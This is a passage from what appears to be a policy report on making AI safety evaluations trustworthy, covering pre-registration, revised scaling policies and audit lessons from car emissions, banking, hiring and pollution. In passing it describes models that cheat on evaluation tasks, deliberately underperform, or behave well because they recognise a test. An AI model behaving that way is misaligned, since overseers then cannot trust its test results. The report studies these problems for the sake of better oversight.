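The protocol also has little track record in safety testing. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods and a choice between two face-recognition systems. Five are reconstructions of existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that people can fill in the form, but not that outsiders believe the results more. The protocol also doesn't cover how to decide whether to deploy a model, which is what a sceptical reader most wants settled in advance.

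### A sample registration

This invented registration adds that decision. It covers one test of whether a model can attack a company's computer network by itself.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model take control of a simulated network of 30 computers without human help? |
| Model version | The version intended for release, with its safeguards removed, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files |
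| Earlier runs | Ten pilot runs on the previous model and none on this one |
| Harness and elicitation | A named version of the harness, maximum reasoning effort, 24 hours per run, and one week of work by two engineers to improve the model's tools on a separate network |
| Number of runs | 60, all reported |
| Main measure | The number of runs in which the model controls the central server |
| Exclusions | Testers replace a run only if the simulation breaks before the model's first action. If this happens more than six times, the test is void |
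| Refusals | Testers repeat a refused run once. If more than three runs still end in refusal, the test can't support a claim that the model lacks the ability |
| Cheating | A run that succeeds through a fault in the simulation counts as a success, and the report also lists it separately |
| Decision after 0 successes | The developer may cite the test as evidence that the model lacks the ability |
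| Decision after 1 to 5 successes | The developer may release the model only with classifiers that block cyberattacks |
| Decision after 6 or more successes | The developer may not release the model until an outside evaluator has tested its safeguards |
| Decision if the test is void | The developer may not base any safety claim on it |
| Deviations | The system card lists each change with its date and reason, and says whether anyone had seen results by then. It also gives the result under the original rule where possible |

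The decision rows answer thezvi's question about what higher number would have made Anthropic say that a model had crossed CB-2. They also prevent the developer from responding to a bad result by calling the test "inconclusive" for a reason it hadn't mentioned before.

A critic could still object to the threshold. If none of the 60 runs succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 5%. But an attacker with a 5% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, assuming failures don't alert the victim. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a success. Registration lets critics and the developer argue about the threshold before anyone knows which one would suit the developer.

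### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has much more experience with registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did.

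None of the teams before 2000 had registered their trials before publication, but all the later teams had. Registration required them to declare their main outcome, so they could no longer measure many things and build the article around the best result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those investigators had been free to choose that measure as their main outcome, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

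Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall. The later trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. But better routine care may have made it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change.

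Another reason for caution is that funding for 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Those investigators can't have registered their trials at the start, although they may have done so before seeing any results. The study is therefore good evidence that something important changed around 2000, but weaker evidence about the effect of registration alone.

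Registration also works badly if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and accepted any change that the article disclosed. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies, such as leaving out a planned outcome or adding a new one without saying so. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

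All five journals had endorsed guidelines that forbid this. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

The registrations were still useful, because without them Goldacre and colleagues could not have found the discrepancies. But each trial took them between one and seven hours to check. If a system card contained 50 registered tests, a checker working at that pace would need 50 to 350 hours, and might have to start again when the next model came out a few months later. Developers could make this much easier by putting each registered plan beside its result.

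### Evidence from psychology

In psychology, the strongest results come from a stricter form of registration called a Registered Report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers can make only minor changes afterwards, with the editor's approval.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt, but it is large enough to suggest that many failures are missing from ordinary articles.

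Registration without the promise to publish had much less effect in another comparison. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. On average, 69% of the results in the registered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. However, the registered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116) and more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed (55% against 23%).

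These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Scheel and colleagues, who counted only the first hypothesis in each article. Van den Akker and colleagues also note that researchers who choose to register may differ from those who don't. But the contrast makes sense, because registration shows how researchers planned a study they later publish but doesn't force them to publish a disappointing one.

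An AI developer could register ten evaluations, publish the three that went well and never mention the others. To get something closer to a Registered Report, it would have to promise to publish every registered result, or let an outside body do so.

### Registering a test before the model exists

AI developers and evaluators don't yet have a settled practice of registering evaluations in advance. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, say AI research venues don't require it and argue that they should. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. That may improve AISI's work, but outsiders can check a result against the plan only if AISI publishes both. The Evaluation Cards collection contained no links to plans recorded before a test, but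 it mostly covers general public benchmarks, so this doesn't show whether any developer has registered a safety test before a release.

Researchers running a heart trial can't see patients' results before it starts, but anyone with access to an AI model can test it privately, keep changing the instructions until the result looks right, and then register that version. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers settle their method on existing models, register it together with a rule for choosing a future model, and run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

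The study examines research that uses AI models as measuring instruments, where "p-hacking" means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. It uses two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the study takes the correct share to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer in about half the pairs.

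Thomas and colleagues tried 11 set-ups with different instructions and settings on two tasks. They counted a set-up as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written in the first task, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time in the second. Across 20 models, 17 of the 23 successful hacks on the first task failed on the next model released, as did 32 of the 44 on the second.

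They then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the model before it, six failed on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result agrees with those from the larger set of earlier models.

The 53% threshold for the diaries is only just above chance, so many of these "hacks" may have been luck. This weakens the evidence that registration protects against a skilled cheat, but it doesn't undermine the basic idea. About 24% of valid diary results passed the threshold, and set-ups that had passed it on one model passed it on the next 27% of the time. Choosing a set-up because it had worked before therefore gave almost no advantage.

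Waiting for a newer model would not have the same effect, because the protection came from choosing the set-up in advance. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 set-ups, so a researcher who was free to search could have found one that worked.

An outside evaluator without early access to a model could use this method unchanged. A developer could register its tests before it finishes training its next model, but the protection might be weaker because models from one company may share weaknesses. When Thomas and colleagues looked at each company's models separately, at least half the hacks still failed to carry over, though some of those groups were very small.

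A dishonest researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. To limit this, AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public. A developer could help by numbering its registrations and accounting for every one in the system card.

### Safety frameworks as a partial registration

Developers' safety frameworks already set some of the rules in advance. If a company says which abilities will trigger which safeguards before it builds a model, it has less freedom to choose the consequences after seeing the results. But frameworks usually don't specify the exact test, the number of runs or the score that would trigger a safeguard. Companies can also rewrite them, and Zhu found that they sometimes do so without clearly disclosing the changes.

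Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. The policy also included an unusually strong consequence. According to Firstpost, the company had to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded its safety controls. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

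Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A serious argument supports this reasoning. If one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses influence over how others build AI. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones.

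In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments". In his reading, the company will now make arguments it finds reasonable and decide whether the benefits are large enough. He also complains that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

thezvi has the stronger argument on registration. Under the old policy, an outsider could at least ask whether a result had triggered the promised consequence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies more on Risk Reports, which the company writes after it knows the results. The policy also provides for external review of these reports, and a good reviewer might catch a weak argument, but that is different from Anthropic saying in advance what would make it stop.

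The old commitment was less firm than it looked, however, because people could disagree about whether a model had reached a given level. According to thezvi, the policy never produced agreement about how risky particular models were, especially in biology. A detailed argument that outsiders can criticise may be more useful than a strict rule that people can't agree how to apply. Anthropic could provide both by stating in each Risk Report which results on the next model would change its conclusion.

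The episode shows that a dated commitment can let outsiders see that a developer has changed its mind, even if it doesn't prevent the change. Anthropic published four more versions of the policy by 8 July 2026, so anyone reading a system card from that summer would need to know which version applied.

### Secret tests and changing models

Publishing a full registration could spoil a secret test or reveal dangerous details. Publishing only a hash of the registration, known as a hashed commitment, can avoid this. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the same file can calculate the same string, changing even a comma produces a different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the file.

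The evaluator publishes a hash of the plan before the test and keeps the plan itself secret. Afterwards, it shows the plan to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one. If the plan is short enough to guess, the evaluator should add a long random number to it before hashing it. The evaluator can also hash the questions and the decision rule separately, so that it can later publish the rule without revealing the questions.

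A matching hash proves only that the plan hasn't changed. The evaluator could have hashed 20 plans and revealed only the one that suited it, so the public record has to show how many plans it hashed. The auditor also has to judge whether the secret plan was good.

Pilots are another gap, because PREP-Eval places them after registration but a developer can run informal ones at any time. It often needs to, because a test that has never been run will probably break. The sample registration therefore includes a question about earlier runs. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a false answer, but an auditor with access to the company's computer logs might find it, and an employee who knew about the runs would have a clear false statement to report.

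Models also keep changing until release. If a developer registers a test on one version and then trains the model for another two weeks, the result may no longer apply. The developer could repeat the test on the final version, or register in advance how much further training would require a repeat. Registration would have required Anthropic to state beforehand that several of Mythos 5.1's biology scores would come from an earlier, helpful-only version, and to explain why those results should apply to the released model.

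The problem is worse for trials with people, which take longer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole study, because an update halfway through would mean participants had used different tools. This makes the result easier to interpret, though the model may be out of date by the time the result is published. Fixing the main measure in advance also helps. A company free to choose its main measure after the novice biology trial could have reported the better results on growing cells instead of those on the core sequence.

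Registration cannot fix a poor test. Registering every detail of Anthropic's DNA-screening test, for example, would not have improved its automatic grader. Registration also cannot stop a model from behaving well because it recognises that it is being tested. It is most useful when the test is already good and readers mainly doubt that the company has reported every attempt.

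## Did fixed, mandated tests earn trust in other fields?

Governments have required standard tests of cars, banks, factories and hiring software. Some tests exposed problems and led people to fix them. Others produced years of good results that bore little relation to what was actually happening.

*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is the best-known account of how a check becomes a formality. He argued that as auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government, auditors often examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations learned to produce records that were easy to audit. This reassured people without showing, for example, that a hospital treated its patients any better. When a scandal revealed that auditors had missed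 something, people usually demanded more auditing.

An audit that checks only whether an AI company followed its own safety framework, as the FRONTIER Act would require of large developers, could easily fit this description. But Power's theory is hard to test by looking at an audit alone, because a formality and a good check can produce the same paperwork. The most useful cases are those where someone also measured what the audit was meant to check.

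### Car emissions

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. For years the official figures came from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Using the same pattern for every car let buyers and regulators compare them, but engineers also knew exactly what to design for.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared the official figures with records from ordinary driving. Its *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) notes that, by the official figures, carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 grams per kilometre two years early.

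ICCT (2016) found that cars' emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Less than half of the reduction claimed since 2001 had happened in practice. Suppose a car's official figure fell from 150 to 100 grams over that period, a cut of 33%. With those gaps, its real emissions would have fallen from about 164 to 142 grams, a cut of 13%.

A later edition, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), used data on about 1.3 million vehicles from eight countries. It put the gap at 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017, with little change after 2015. The figures differ slightly between editions, but the pattern is the same.

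No laboratory test can match every driver, so some gap is unavoidable. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review in a scientific journal, lists driving behaviour, the vehicle's configuration and traffic among the factors that affect emissions. The growth of the gap is more worrying. If drivers and roads had stayed much the same, the gap would have stayed fairly constant as long as the test remained equally realistic. Most likely, carmakers got better at the test faster than they improved their cars, and they could do much of this without breaking any rule.

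Volkswagen broke the rules by fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory. American regulators accused the company of this in September 2015. The cars controlled their nitrogen oxide emissions properly during the test and much less well on the road. Researchers had found the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Repeating the laboratory test, however carefully, would not have exposed the fraud.

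The EU has since introduced a more realistic laboratory test and added tests on public roads for nitrogen oxides and particles. Traffic, weather and routes vary, so engineers can't prepare for one fixed sequence. But the on-road limits do not cover carbon dioxide, so its official figures still come from the laboratory.

ICCT (2015) predicted that the new laboratory test would cut the carbon dioxide gap roughly in half, but warned that carmakers might find new loopholes. It also called for tests of randomly selected production cars, so that manufacturers couldn't prepare a special car for the test. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, ICCT measured a gap of 8% for cars registered in Germany in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. These figures cover one country, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier European ones,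 but they suggest that the new test was a big improvement and that the gap began to widen within a few years.

### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test estimates a bank's losses in an imagined recession and checks whether its capital, the money from shareholders, could absorb them. American regulators ran one on the country's largest banks in early 2009, during the financial crisis. They published estimated losses for each bank and told about half the banks to raise more capital. The government had promised to provide that capital if private investors would not.

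Investors became noticeably calmer after the results came out. Other rescue measures were in place by then, so the change can't be attributed to the test alone. But the results gave investors information they could check against their own estimates, and the bad news came with a plan for dealing with it.

European regulators published their own test in July 2010, and nearly every bank passed, including Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. By November, the Irish government had asked for an international rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks.

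Investors had good reasons to doubt the European test even before then. Many feared that a euro-area government would default on its debts, but the test counted losses only on government bonds that banks held for trading, not on the much larger amount they intended to keep. National supervisors also did much of the work, and they had little reason to find that their banks needed a rescue if their government could not afford one.

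When almost every bank passes, a pass does little to distinguish strong banks from weak ones. The American regulators gained credibility by publishing bad results, which they could do because a bank that failed the test would get capital instead of collapsing. A government that tests AI models might face similar pressure to find nothing wrong if it has not decided what to do when a model fails.

### Hiring software in New York

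New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of these cases to AI safety testing, because it requires audits of automated systems. Since July 2023, employers using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent "bias audit" no more than a year old. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool is in use.

The central measure is the impact ratio:

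impact ratio = selection rate for one group / selection rate for the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. For tools that score candidates, the audit instead compares how often members of each group score above the median.

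Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might face a discrimination claim under another. The city relied on publicity to make employers behave better, much as California does with SB 53.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators examine 391 employers. The students found public audit reports from only 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from only 13 (3.3%).

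The law gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their software counts as a covered tool, so the other employers had not necessarily broken it. When an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it doesn't use such software, thinks the law does not apply, or is ignoring the law. This is the "null compliance" of the title, and it also makes the published audits harder to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Employers with worse ratios may have decided that the law did not cover them, in which case the good results would partly reflect who chose to publish.

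Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies), although over 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report. The researchers found no public register of audits. Some employers or auditors also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so applicants could not see whether a tool had become fairer.

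Many audits also lacked information about some applicants' race or sex. Suppose an audit includes 100 men, 50 of whom advance, and 100 women, 45 of whom advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.9. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex and none of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.6. That is an extreme assumption, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often be enough to push a tool's ratio below 0.8.

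The auditors had considerable freedom too. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out data from particular periods if the published summary discloses this. Two respectable auditors could therefore reach different results on the same tool.

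The people the law was meant to protect gained little from it. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study by Wright and colleagues, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. An applicant who found one would have to work out what an impact ratio meant for them, and would probably still need the job.

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller also reported poor enforcement in an audit of the city department responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

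*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's account of the findings, reports that the department found one problem in a review of 32 companies where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that the law was working, because people who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain about it. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

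### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers changed the audit system for a randomly chosen group of plants and measured the results. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private audit firms, which were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator in a fixed format.

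The system looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Yet prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half kept the existing system, while the rest had a new one with four changes:

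- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

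Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The engineers' readings did not cluster there, so the plants were not simply keeping their pollution just under the limit.

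| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' passes over engineers' passes, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

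These results give a rough idea of how informative a pass was. Under the old system, about 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit and false passes made up about 29% of all readings, so a reading over the limit had roughly a 65% chance of passing. Assuming that auditors passed every reading that was really within the limit, a pass was only about 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for one over it, and would raise a reader's belief that a reading was within the limit from 50% to about 61%. Under the new system, a reading over the limit had only about a 14% chance of passing, so a pass would raise that belief from 50% to about 88%. These estimates are approximate because pollution can change between two visits, but the difference is large.

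Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. This matters for people who want more trained AI evaluators, because the old system already had auditors who could report accurately but whose incentives discouraged it.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

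The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The regulator's penalties explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator warned the plant of closure or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases, but it did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

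Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they could not separate the effects of each. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped, but random assignment may also have been necessary. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting work. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive.

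*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar separation for AI, in which a common fund would choose and pay the assessors.

### What made the difference

Power's account fits the New York law well, because employers could comply by publishing a document, even if nobody used it and the tool treated applicants unfairly. The account fits Gujarat's old system less neatly, since auditors there were supposed to measure the pollution itself, not just check paperwork. Those audits still became a formality because the plants paid the auditors and hardly anybody checked their readings.

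The reformed system is also good evidence that this outcome isn't inevitable. It kept the same form, regulator and pollution limits, and many of the same auditors, but the auditors began to report much more accurately. Power could reply that the engineers' visits were just another layer of auditing, which might in time become a ritual too, and Duflo and colleagues' worry about collusion partly supports him. But the engineers, unlike the auditors they checked, were measuring the pollution a second time and did not depend on the plants for work.

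| Case | Independent check | Consequence of a bad result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon dioxide test | Outside researchers, with no role in the rule | None for high emissions on the road | The gap widened to about 40% |
| US bank test, 2009 | Government supervisors | The bank had to raise capital | Investors became calmer |
| European bank test, 2010 | Mostly national supervisors | Few banks received a bad result | Irish banks passed, then needed support |
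| New York hiring audits | Auditors chosen by employers | None under this law | Few employers published audits |
| Gujarat, old system | Almost none | Fines or closure for serious violations | Auditors often filed false reports |
| Gujarat, new system | Unannounced repeat measurements | The same penalties, plus lower pay for inaccurate auditors | False reports fell by about 80% |

The tests changed behaviour when someone independent checked actual performance and a bad result had consequences the tested organisation cared about. Independent measurement wasn't enough by itself. ICCT published evidence of the gap between laboratory and road results for years while the gap grew, because European carmakers had to meet only the laboratory figure. Penalties weren't enough either, since Gujarat could already close a plant but rarely had a reliable report to act on.

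A fixed driving cycle gave carmakers a target they could meet without improving their cars as much on the road. In Gujarat, though, only a shared method of measuring the same pollutants made it possible for engineers' readings to show that the auditors' were false. A standard AI evaluation could be useful for the same reason, provided someone other than the developer repeats it and also checks how the model behaves outside the test.

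Accuracy and trust are also different outcomes. Duflo and colleagues did not ask whether people living near the plants believed the new audits. The American bank test reassured investors, but their confidence alone does not prove that the test's loss estimates were right.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor because both sides agreed on what to measure and how. AI safety has no equivalent measure of harm. An outside evaluator who repeats the Virology Capabilities Test can confirm the score, but not how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

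Real outcomes are also much easier to collect for cars than for AI catastrophes. Every driver uses fuel, so ICCT could compare the official figures with records from everyday driving, but nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to see which safety tests predicted them. The comparison with cars works much better for common AI problems, such as false claims about finished work or refusals of harmless requests, because a company can count these in ordinary use and an outsider could check a random sample.

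AI products also change much faster. Half of the repeat measurements in Gujarat took place within about ten days of the audit, and a factory is unlikely to have replaced its machinery in that time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The gap in car emissions took 14 years to grow from 9% to 42%, while models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier in 14 months. If a regulator updated AI tests as slowly as Europe updated its car rules, the tests would usually target the problems of the previous generation of models.

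Volkswagen's defeat device is the closest parallel to evaluation awareness, but it was an easier problem in some ways. Engineers had to write the software, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no separate piece of code to find.

Surprise tests are also harder to arrange for AI models. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls better that day, which is one reason the engineers arrived unannounced. An evaluator can test an AI model without warning its developer, but the model may still detect that the task looks artificial. Studying the model during real work is the nearest equivalent to driving a car on an ordinary road. This can start inside the company before release, but the full range of users and attackers appears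 only afterwards, when a dangerous model may already have done harm.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI, which has only a few leading developers and few evaluators with the right skills. An evaluator may need months to understand one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in complicated fields such as financial auditing, and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. That would give AI evaluators time to learn how a company works, but also more time to become friendly with the people they check.

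## What do outside parties need before they accept a result?

Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution accurately once the plants no longer chose or paid them and someone else repeated their measurements. People who write standards for AI evaluators want similar protections. But AI evaluators depend more on the company they examine than the Gujarat auditors did, because the company owns the model, the computers that run it and the records of what the model has done.

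### What each condition guards against

Most proposals cover some of these six conditions.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Access to models, records and staff | The evaluator tests a weaker version of the model, or sees only what the developer picks |
| Independence from the developer's money | A critical finding costs the evaluator its next contract |
| Control over the questions | The developer asks only the questions it expects to do well on |
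| Enough time | The evaluator misses rare problems or relies on the developer's summary |
| Freedom to publish | The developer delays or removes bad findings |
| Disclosure of omissions | Readers mistake a partial account for a complete one |

An evaluator can refuse payment from developers, as METR does, but it still depends on them for access, and a developer that dislikes its report can invite a different evaluator next time.

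Developers also have good reasons for some limits. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A report that describes a security weakness before the company has fixed it could help an attacker. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is normal in computer security, but it needs a deadline, because otherwise a developer could postpone a report indefinitely by delaying the repair.

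### What the published standards cover

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. For example, if a developer could edit the report before publication, readers should know, so they can decide how much it matters. But an evaluator could meet every condition and still run a poor test.

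OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) deals mainly with the quality of the test. OpenAI asks evaluators to say whether they are measuring a capability, testing safeguards or comparing models, and to choose a harness suited to that purpose. It also asks them to report the time, attempts and computing allowed, and to explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance.

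OpenAI's examples show how much these details matter. When AISI gave models ten times as much computing in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A score from the smaller budget would have been accurate but would have understated what a well-funded attacker could do. METR first estimated the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, at about 13 hours, then cut it to about 6 after reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks it passed.

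OpenAI's playbook lists what a report should disclose, but the list leaves out who paid the evaluator and who could edit the text, so a report could follow the playbook without mentioning either. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model tends to misbehave, which is the main subject of the embedded assessments OpenAI announced later that year.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance agreed by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the United States, the EU and Japan. It covers only existing tests that software can grade automatically. The network advises evaluators to define beforehand what they want to measure, compare automatic grades with human judgement on a sample, and record every change to the prompts or scoring and its effect on the results.

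This is good advice for somebody starting an evaluation business, and UK AISI says that agreeing on such practices should make results easier to compare. But the guidance excludes tests of safeguards, multi-step agents and tendencies to misbehave, as well as studies of how much a model helps people. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so two evaluators could follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model.

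Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

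Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require more confidential information, less reliance on company statements and a broader look at the company. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so nobody can currently offer an audit that would satisfy a reader who thinks a developer may be lying.

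The proposal also guards against evaluators becoming too friendly with developers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body would oversee the auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that already evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would gain influence if governments adopted the plan. That is a reason to examine it carefully, but these contributors also know best which kinds of access developers refuse.

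The UK institute has been more cautious about verdicts. When it published its approach to testing in February 2024, it called safety testing a nascent science and said it did not aim to designate any system as safe. Its recent report on Claude Mythos Preview likewise did not certify the model, though it gave scores and explained the limits of its simulations. The international guidance avoids interpretation altogether.

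The assurance levels partly address the institute's concern, because an auditor using an immature method can report low confidence instead of refusing to report anything. But a company could still advertise that it had "passed an AAL-1 audit", and most customers would not know that AAL-1 is the lowest level.

### METR's report on four developers

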